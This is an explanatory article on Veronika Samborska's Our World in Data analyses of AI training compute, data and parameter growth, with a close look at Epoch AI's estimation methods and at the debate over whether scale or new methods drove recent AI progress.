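# Veronika Samborska's Our World in Data analyses of AI compute and capability trends

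## Who is Veronika Samborska, and what was her part in Our World in Data's work on AI?

Veronika Samborska is a data scientist who worked from 2023 to 2026 at Our World in Data, a free online publication about global problems such as poverty, disease and climate change. Some of her work there was on artificial intelligence (AI). She wrote one article about AI by herself, "Scaling up", in January 2025. She also co-wrote a short text on the computation used to train AI models, and is credited with three colleagues for the site's main AI page. The numbers in the article and the short text come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on when AI models came out, how large they are, and how much computation their developers used to train them.

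Max Roser, who teaches at the University of Oxford, began Our World in Data in 2011 and still edits it. It is a project of Global Change Data Lab, a British charity. The project's licence lets anyone reprint its articles and charts if they name the source.

Our World in Data's team list of November 2026 includes Samborska among former members. Her author page, Our World in Data's *Veronika Samborska*, and her university profile, the Oxford Martin School's *Dr Veronika Samborska*, are older and still read as if she were on the staff. She has an Oxford doctorate in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models to study the brain, and she worked on the Financial Times's data journalism team before joining the site. Besides AI, her author page covers global temperatures, wildfires, the growth of cities, heart disease, plastic pollution, oil spills, tourism and terrorism. In March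 2025, she and Hannah Ritchie, the site's deputy editor, published an article there on how "cool" years are now hotter than the warm years of the past.

### "Scaling up" and its vocabulary

Samborska is the only author of Our World in Data's *Scaling up*, published on 20 January 2025, and she writes in the first person. She argues that AI's recent progress came more from building larger systems than from scientific breakthroughs. She thanks Roser, Charlie Giattino, Edouard Mathieu and Daniel Bachler for comments and ideas on both the text and the visualizations. The argument is hers, but the rest of the team probably contributed to the charts.

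In the article, "larger" refers to three things, each with its own unit. The first is training data, measured in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. Four tokens make about three English words, so a 3,000-word essay is roughly 4,000 tokens. The second is the model's size, measured by its number of parameters. Parameters are numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and Samborska compares them to knobs. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

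The third is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> of them, or a million billion. Hardware makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, but here FLOP always refers to an amount, not a speed. Samborska calculates that one high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year would perform about 1.1 million petaFLOP. "Scaling" means increasing training compute, training data and parameters, usually together, because a model trained on more data needs more parameters to store what it learns, and more parameters require more arithmetic.

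Giattino and Samborska's short text on training compute, *Training computation of notable AI systems has doubled every 6 months*, is a Data Insight, the site's name for a few paragraphs built around one chart. The title gives the figure that readers most often meet from this body of work. If a quantity grows at a constant rate with a doubling time of *T* months, it multiplies by 2<sup>12/*T*</sup> each year. A doubling time of six months therefore means a factor of 4 in one year, and of 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, in ten.

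Growth like that is hard to show on an ordinary chart, because an axis tall enough for the largest model leaves almost all the older ones flat along the bottom. The charts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, such as ten. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The scale also makes large differences look small, so two dots a finger's width apart may represent models that differ tenfold in training compute.

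### Who gets the credit for the rest

Our World in Data's main page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*, gathers charts, Data Insights and articles. Its suggested citation lists Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Max Roser. Mathieu heads the site's data and research team. Giattino, who joined as a researcher and later led communications, also left in 2026, so two of the four no longer work there.

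Five of the six articles on the page came out between December 2022 and the end of March 2023. Only "Scaling up", from her time at the site, is dated later. For almost two years, then, the team's AI work consisted mostly of updating charts and writing short texts about them, which leaves few bylines.

Misattribution is most likely with individual charts. The citations under the AI charts list the same four people, who may not have made the charts. Our World in Data's *Metadata reference*, the site's documentation for its own staff, explains that staff tag each set of numbers with one to three topics, and the first tag determines which topic page appears in the citation. The citation takes its names from that page. For example, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, a chart of Microsoft's estimates for early 2026, has the same four names and would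 have them whoever had made it. The order of the names doesn't show who made a chart either, because an older chart page, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, lists Giattino first and Mathieu second.

The citation also leaves out Julia Broden, a data analyst who, according to the team list, helped with the AI page in 2022, before Samborska arrived.

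Our World in Data publishes the programs that process its data in a public repository, *etl*, whose almost 17,000 recorded changes might show who wrote the steps for the AI charts. The repository's front page does not show this, and even the full history would not identify who chose a chart or worded its subtitle. It is also unclear who wrote other Data Insights on AI, such as *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years*, about the shift toward models that work with text, and *The length of software tasks AI systems can do on their own*, about how long a job an AI system can finish without help. Samborska may have written either, both or neither. She may also have made the site's charts of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI systems, but this is not known either. All of these are best treated as the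 team's work.

### How Epoch AI's data reaches the site

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on a few hundred machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a paper they published in 2022 on trends in training compute did well enough that they founded an organization to continue the work. Epoch AI is now an independent American nonprofit. In its report on 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 21 full-time staff and about $5 million in spending.

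Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,700 models, the oldest from the 1950s. The charts discussed here show only the models it calls notable. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a model qualifies if it meets at least one of five criteria: it improved on the state of the art, researchers cited it heavily, it had over a million monthly users, it was historically important, or it cost more than a million dollars to train. Developers publish some of the training compute figures, and Epoch AI estimates the others.

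Our World in Data downloads this database, processes it and draws the charts. The credit line under the compute chart reads "Epoch AI (2026) – with major processing by Our World in Data". The site's documentation calls processing "minor" if staff only rename things, multiply by a constant (to change units, for example) or drop missing values. Everything else is "major", including a simple count. For the compute chart, the only processing the site describes is sorting the models into those whose developers reported the training compute and those for which Epoch AI estimated it. For another chart, *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, the staff merge Epoch AI's labels for types of organization and put combinations with fewer than 20 models under "Other".

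A more important step is that the site fits its own trend lines through Epoch AI's data and calculates the growth rates printed beside them. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), an automatic log of one update, compares the data the site fetched on 30 August 2026 with its copy from 19 August. In those eleven days, the table of roughly 1,050 models gained three entries, all from Chinese companies, and lost one, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek. Only one of the new entries had a figure for training compute. The fitted lines for training compute, data and parameters all shifted very slightly as a result. The growth rates on these charts can therefore change when the data is updated, so two people who quote the same chart a year apart may give different numbers without either being wrong.

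Samborska promised in *Scaling up* that the team would update the key figures every month. Most Our World in Data datasets change only once a year, according to the staff guide *Auto regular updates*. The team seems to have roughly kept the promise, and to have continued the updates after she left. In early December 2026 the compute chart used data that the site had retrieved on 26 November, with the next update due in January 2027. (The same page gives 12 March 2025 as the date of the last update, but this appears to be the dataset's version label, which has the same date in the August log.) The text of *Scaling up* was not kept current in the same way. A copy archived in September 2026 still has the wording of January 2025, with October 2024 as the latest data point, so readers who want current figures have to use the charts.

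"Data supplier" is a safer term than "partner" for Epoch AI, because nothing that it or Our World in Data has published on the point describes their relationship as a partnership. In *Work with our experts*, Epoch AI calls itself a data provider for Stanford University's annual AI Index, and its named partners and clients also include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British government's technology department and an American institute for research on electric power. Our World in Data is not there, nor is it among the collaborations for 2024 and 2025 in Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. Some of these lists are openly incomplete, so they do not quite rule out an agreement. But Our World in Data would not need one to use Epoch AI's data, which is published for anyone to use, and it describes its own role in *Our journey* as bringing the work of good data providers to the public in a form people can understand.

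Any error in Epoch AI's estimate for a model also appears in Our World in Data's chart, so the chart does not independently confirm Epoch AI's figures. Most of Epoch AI's funding comes from donations. The largest recent one was $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to a later version of Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models are in the database, have both commissioned other work from Epoch AI. It discloses these commissions, and they are not evidence of bias in the compute figures.

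### What the AI page is for, and who has reused the work

The Our World in Data team gives a political reason for publishing on AI. It believes a technology with such large possible benefits and harms should concern everyone, yet the decisions about it rest with "a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers". The team wants to help change that by giving the public the means to follow what is happening. Roser's article for the site, *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, published in December 2022 before Samborska joined, argues that a few people at technology firms will make those decisions by default if the wider public does not become informed. Samborska ends "Scaling up" with the milder remark that changes of this size are worth tracking early.

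This is a position about who should take part in the decisions, and a reader can reject it and still use the charts. It may give the team some reason to prefer charts that get people's attention, such as one with a line that doubles every six months.

The open licence has helped the work spread. Voronoi, a chart-sharing site, carries the full Data Insight on training compute, with a closing note crediting Giattino and Samborska as its writers. HumanProgress, a website that collects evidence of long-run improvement in human life, reprinted most of it under the title *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*, with the closing credit "From Our World in Data". Both copies keep the comparison between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 100 million times as much training compute eleven years later.

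## How fast did the inputs to AI training grow, according to her charts?

In each of the three charts in "Scaling up", a dot represents one notable model, its height shows the amount of one input on a logarithmic scale, and a line runs through the models from 2010 onward. When Samborska wrote the article, the latest model shown was from October 2024.

The earliest dot on the data chart is Theseus, a robotic mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. It learned a maze by bumping into walls and recording them in relay circuits. The maze had 40 walls, so Samborska counts 40 data points for Theseus, and 40 parameters too. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained on almost 13 trillion tokens. Going from 40 to 13 trillion takes about 38 doublings, or one every 23 months on average, but most of the doublings came late in that period. The table shows her rates since 2010,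 with the yearly and total growth they imply.

| Input | Doubling time since 2010 | Growth per year | Growth from January 2010 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, all models | 9 to 10 months | 2.3 to 2.5 times | 200,000 to 800,000 times |
| Training data, large language models | about 7.6 months | 3 times | 11 million times |
| Parameters | about 12 months | 2 times | 28,000 times |
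| Training compute | about 6 months | 4 times | 760 million times |

Training compute grew 760 million times between 2010 and October 2024. If it had kept doubling roughly every two years, as it did before 2010, it would have grown about 170 times.

Samborska illustrates the growth in training data with OpenAI's language models. GPT-2, from 2019, was trained on an estimated 4 billion tokens, or about 3 billion words, which is less than the 4.6 billion words in the English Wikipedia in September 2024. GPT-4's training data was more than 2,000 times as long as Wikipedia. The data grew about 3,250-fold in the four years between the two models, or more than sevenfold a year. Her rate for language models in general is only threefold a year, so two flagship models from one company are a poor measure of the trend. Her main example for parameters is GPT-3, whose parameters would take up about 700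 gigabytes on a disk. The largest parameter count in the data she uses was 1.6 trillion, for a model called QMoE.

The most compute-intensive model in the article reached 50 billion petaFLOP (5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP), which is also Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The graphics card she uses for comparison, an NVIDIA RTX 3090, would need about 45,000 years to do that much computation at full capacity. Training runs never reach full capacity, and large ones typically get 30 to 50 percent of it, according to *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation. At those rates, one card would need roughly 90,000 to 150,000 years.

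Most of the growth in compute came from spending more money. Samborska writes that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, which is a 1.3-fold increase each year. For compute to grow fourfold a year, other factors, mainly developers' spending, had to grow about threefold a year.

### Do the three rates fit together?

They should, at least roughly, because there is a standard approximation that connects them:

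training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For GPT-3, Epoch AI's figure of 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the 175 billion parameters therefore imply about 300 billion tokens.

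Because the formula multiplies data by parameters, their yearly growth rates multiply too. If data grows 2.4 times a year and parameters grow 2 times a year, compute should grow 4.8 times a year, doubling every 5.3 months. Samborska's compute trend is 4 times a year. That is fairly close for three rounded numbers, but the difference compounds, and by October 2024 the amounts of compute projected from the two rates would differ about 15-fold.

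The chart of training data mixes units. According to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), a data point is an image for a vision model, a word for a language model and a timestep for a game-playing model, and only models in the same domain are directly comparable. A single trend line through all of them therefore has no clear unit, and I would trust the growth rate for language models more.

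The data chart also counts each example only once, while training compute includes every pass over the data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, so one pass over 4 billion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, about 50 times as much. Either OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text about 50 times, or at least one of the figures is wrong. If such repetition became rarer over the years, compute would grow more slowly than the formula predicts, as it did. The spread of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, has the same effect.

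The charts don't cover the same models either, because each includes only models for which Epoch AI has a figure for that input. The check is also partly circular, because Epoch AI often uses this same formula to calculate a model's training compute when the developer doesn't publish it.

### Record models and the average model

The main example in Giattino and Samborska's Data Insight implies that training compute doubled about every five months, faster than the six months in its title. Compute grew by a factor of 100 million in the 11 years between AlexNet and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is 26.6 doublings in 132 months. Doubling every six months would have increased it by a factor of only about 4 million.

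Both numbers can be right because AlexNet and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were at or near the top in training compute when they came out, whereas the six-month figure is the slope of a line through all notable models, many of them small. PeptideBERT, a biology model from August 2023, used a tenth of AlexNet's training compute and a billionth of Gemini's. Models like this hold down the average compute while the record keeps rising. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown 4.1 times a year since 2010 for all notable models, but 5.3 times a year for models that ranked in the top ten at release. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 5.9 and 5.0 months, almost exactly the two in the Data Insight.

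The older history comes from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the paper for which Epoch AI's founders first built the database. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 systems and found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.6 months after. The Data Insight also gives 21 months for the earlier period, which Samborska's article rounds to two years. But the pre-2010 figure is based on 19 models spread over almost six decades, and its error range is 17 to 29 months.

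Earlier estimates had varied much more. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found that it took more than two years to double from 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples (Amodei and Hernandez had 15 systems) and to treating two trends as one. They proposed that a separate group of very large models began with DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015, and that compute in this group doubled only every ten months. They had data on 16 such models and said they were not confident in the distinction.

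Epoch AI has since redefined large models as the top ten. On the 2024 data, the old definition would have given growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3. Growth in the top ten seems to have slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our World in Data (Samborska) | All notable | 2010 to October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months |
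| Sevilla and colleagues | All in their dataset | 2010 to 2022 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, later update | All notable | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.4 or 4.7 times | 5.6 or 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |

Epoch AI's later update gives a growth rate of 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 in its results table, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2, and doesn't explain the difference. Samborska's doubling time of "approximately every six months", which equals growth of 4 times a year, is a fair rounding of any of the rates for all notable models, though slightly slow. It is less safe for extrapolation because over 15 years, growth of 4.4 times a year ends up about four times higher than growth of 4 times a year.

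### How a model gets its dot

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the criteria a model must first meet to count as notable. "Highly cited" now means more than 5,000 citations, up from 1,000 in the 2022 paper. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 prices or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. To count as state of the art, a model normally has to lead on a recognized benchmark. Epoch AI's staff can also add models at their discretion. When a model comes in several sizes, they prefer the one that used the most compute.

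Epoch AI then needs a compute figure for the model. If the developer hasn't published one, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, using the formula above or a more detailed version of it. If it lacks the information for that, it estimates compute from the hardware used. For example, OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of chip time. Epoch AI multiplied this by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the chip's top speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed 30 percent utilization, and got 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

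For some recent commercial models, even the hardware is not public, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose training compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's scores.

These figures cover only the training run that produced the model. They leave out experiments and failed attempts because researchers rarely report them, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains. The charts therefore understate the resources needed to develop a model.

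Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31, each with 90 percent confidence. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Its central figure is 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a range from about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>, roughly twice GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for any model in its 2025 list.

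### What errors and missing models do to the line

The compute estimate for a single model can therefore be very uncertain. If compute doubles every six months, a threefold error moves a model about 10 months along the trend, a tenfold error about 20 months, and a 31-fold error about two and a half years. Ranking two recent models by compute makes little sense if both estimates are speculative and close together.

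The long-term trend is much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Errors that are too high for some models and too low for others mostly cancel out, and with 428 models in Epoch AI's fit, one wrong estimate changes the yearly growth factor by less than 1 percent. Errors that all go in the same direction have a larger effect. If the estimates were right in 2010 but became steadily more inflated, until those of October 2024 were 31 times too high, the true doubling time would be about 7.2 months instead of 6. With a final error of 3 times, it would be 6.3 months. Even with a 31-fold error, growth would still be far faster than before 2010, because the error is small compared with the 760-million-fold rise.

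Growth estimates are less certain over short periods. For the 27 months up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That range is too wide to show whether the trend had sped up, slowed down or stayed the same.

Changing the definition of training compute can affect the figures more than ordinary errors do. In 2021 Lyzhov calculated that GPT-3 needed 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program. In Epoch AI's more recent list, the ratio is nearly 480. The estimates probably differ because most of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into simulating games to learn from, which one can count as training or leave out. In 2024 Epoch AI found that two AlphaGo models were enough to distort the trend for top models, and excluded them from its preferred fit.

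The choice of models could also bias the line, probably upward in most cases. The cost criterion admits models because they are expensive, and the number of expensive models grows every year. Small academic models need time to collect 5,000 citations, so recent ones are more likely to be missing. Epoch AI adds the most prominent releases within days but can take months to add others, which tilts the newest part of the chart toward large models. Epoch AI also warns that the true number of models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, well below the level of the largest models, could easily be four times what it projects from its own data.

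Secrecy about leading models probably makes compute growth look slightly slower than it was. Epoch AI's list up to September 2025 has no compute figure for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4, three of that year's leading models, which seem almost certain to have used more compute than the average notable model. Estimates based on benchmark scores can also be wrong. If a company's training methods are unusually efficient, its models score better than their compute would predict, and Epoch AI's method will overestimate the compute for all of them. Epoch AI states that its fit assumes unbiased estimates, which is the assumption most worth doubting for recent models.

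### The chart in late 2026

The compute chart has changed since Samborska's article. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) colored models by domain, such as language, images or games, and measured compute in petaFLOP. By late November 2026, Our World in Data had merged the separate charts into one, "Notable AI models", where readers choose between compute, parameters and data. Compute is now in FLOP, and the colors can separate reported compute figures from estimated ones.

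This is an improvement, since readers can now see how much of the recent trend depends on estimates. But Our World in Data puts every model without a developer's figure under "Estimated by Epoch AI", so a careful count of operations has the same color as a guess from benchmark scores.

In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is ten times the compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the record in "Scaling up", and would take about 450,000 years on Samborska's graphics card. Grok 4 came out 19 months after Gemini, so the record doubled about every 5.7 months, in line with her trend.

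Grok 4 dates from July 2025, however. If the record had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026. There may well have been larger runs that Epoch AI could not estimate. The summary may also be out of date, since its figure for the largest AI data center is less than half the figure Epoch AI published in November. Or the companies may have used their computing power for other things for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was the newer flagship.

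Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, gives the most recent growth rate. It estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Samborska's fourfold growth is at the low end of the 90 percent interval, which runs from 4 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000 times, which would take 5.7 years at the fivefold rate. This suggests that the estimate mostly describes growth up to late 2025 and gives little information about 2026.

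Only the developers can fill that gap. On 7 December 2026, in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) announced an Our World in Data article she wrote with colleagues that asks AI companies to publish the training compute of each model. She points out that the companies already know the figures and could release them right away.

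## Was scale more important than new ideas, as she argued?

In the subtitle of "Scaling up", Samborska claims that the path to recent AI "has been more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". Her claim in the text is weaker. She writes that "a lot of" the recent improvement came from scaling up existing systems, and grants that scientific advances "played a role". That could be true even if new methods contributed more than scale did.

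The strong version of her argument depends on three claims: that the inputs to training grew, that larger inputs make models better, and that scale contributed more than new methods. Her charts show the first, whatever the exact growth rates were. She cites research on "scaling laws" for the second. The third requires a measure of how much methods improved, which her article for Our World in Data doesn't give.

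Her endnote to the thesis weakens it further. It cites "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper in which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. The transformer is as clear an example of a new method as any in recent AI. The site's own Data Insight on language-based systems credits transformers with their rise.

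### What the scaling laws establish

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because text is never fully predictable.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute<sup>−0.05</sup>. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, the increase that a six-month doubling time produces in ten years. Details such as the network's depth relative to its width hardly mattered.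 This progress is slow, but a developer with enough money can rely on it.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and corrected the recipe. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. Hoffmann's team found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

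loss = 1.69 + 406 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

The first term is the loss that no model can avoid, the second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its penalties are 0.05 and 0.25. Most of its avoidable loss came from a lack of data, so Hoffmann's team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, so its predicted loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5 percent of the questions correctly and Gopher 60 percent.

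These results support Samborska's second claim, at least for predicting text. But Chinchilla beat Gopher because DeepMind had a better idea of how to use the same compute, so its success is hard to count as evidence that scale mattered more than ideas.

### How fast did methods improve?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated how much scale and methods each contributed. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same standard texts. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. This yearly factor captures the improvement that scale can't explain, which the field calls algorithmic progress.

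"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. The paper also divided up the improvement using Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. By this measure, scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains and methods for 5 to 40 percent. Scale accounted for 81 percent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3.

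This study is the best evidence for the strong version of her thesis, though her article, published ten months later, doesn't cite it. The study has two main weaknesses. Models got larger and methods got better in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. It also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterward.

A later paper from a partly overlapping team attributes more progress to better methods than to scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then compared models within each of three LLaMA families from Meta. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds. They inferred that the rest of the improvement at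 the frontier came from better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year.

To see what these rates imply for her thesis, suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year, as in her chart, and that efficiency multiplies it. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and compute's share of the total is

ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln *e*)

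where *e* is the yearly gain in efficiency. If *e* is 2.8, which is what halving every eight months amounts to, compute supplies 57 percent of the growth. If *e* is 6, it supplies 44 percent. The two contributions are equal when *e* is 4.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 57% (70% to 43%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | 44% (100% to 26%) |

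The central estimate in the second row is very uncertain. Two of the LLaMA families gave gains of about 4 and 5 times a year, while the third gave about 20, and the team could not explain why. With a range of 1 to 50, the data fit almost any division of credit between scale and new ideas.

### Why the split itself may be wrong

The calculation assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one, which is often untrue. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>.

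Suppose a company adopts this design and also scales up from 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Together, the two changes are equivalent to a 400,000-fold increase in compute. If the company adopts the design first, the design provides a 1.1-fold gain and scaling provides the rest, so the design accounts for under 1 percent of the logarithmic growth. If it scales up first, the design provides a 4-fold gain and accounts for about 11 percent. The company ends up with the same model either way. Shapley values average the shares from the two orders to give a single number, but that number reflects the convention of averaging as much as what caused the growth.

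Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this problem affects most of the historical gains. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and the savings did not grow with scale. However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, did grow with compute. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one.

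When they extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, that switch and the move from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's made up 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 has 6,000 times as many. If they are right, though, one breakthrough accounts for most of the algorithmic progress up to 2023, and its benefit was so large only because developers kept scaling, so it makes little sense to ask whether scale or ideas mattered more.

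Better training data is also hard to classify as either scale or new ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Samborska contrasts larger systems with scientific breakthroughs, and filtering web pages well is neither. The estimates by Ho's teams count such filtering as algorithmic progress. The experiments by Patel and Han went only up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so the ratio between the gains from data and from model recipes could be quite different for leading models.

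### Compute after pretraining

Samborska notes that some organizations now use more compute during inference, when a model produces its answers. Her charts could not show this development. Her example is OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each. When it made 1,000 attempts and a scoring program chose among them, it solved 93 percent. The second result took about a thousand times as much inference compute, while the model's training compute was the same.

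Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before, and they link the faster progress to reasoning models like o1. Their estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for training compute but not inference compute. If a model scores higher because it thinks for longer, their method counts the gain as algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from using more compute. The sixfold figure therefore probably understates the contribution of scale.

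Reinforcement learning can also raise scores when pretraining is unchanged. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight reasoning models that predict text equally well, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. Roughly half of the recent progress in these models seems to have come from something other than better text prediction.

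Pretraining still matters. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Both scale and better methods lower loss, so the acceleration doesn't show which was responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. His position fits Samborska's view better than the Sonnet scores do.

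### Jared Kaplan's figures for 2026

The most direct challenge to her thesis comes from Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He adds that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

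That ceiling is only twice the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. At her fourfold yearly rate, the record would have reached roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026, far above the ceiling. For these models, training compute can't explain most of the improvement since 2023.

In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic is not hiding a large second stage of training. But the word "most" matters, because Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, as another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out. Evidence from one company also doesn't establish what happened at the others.

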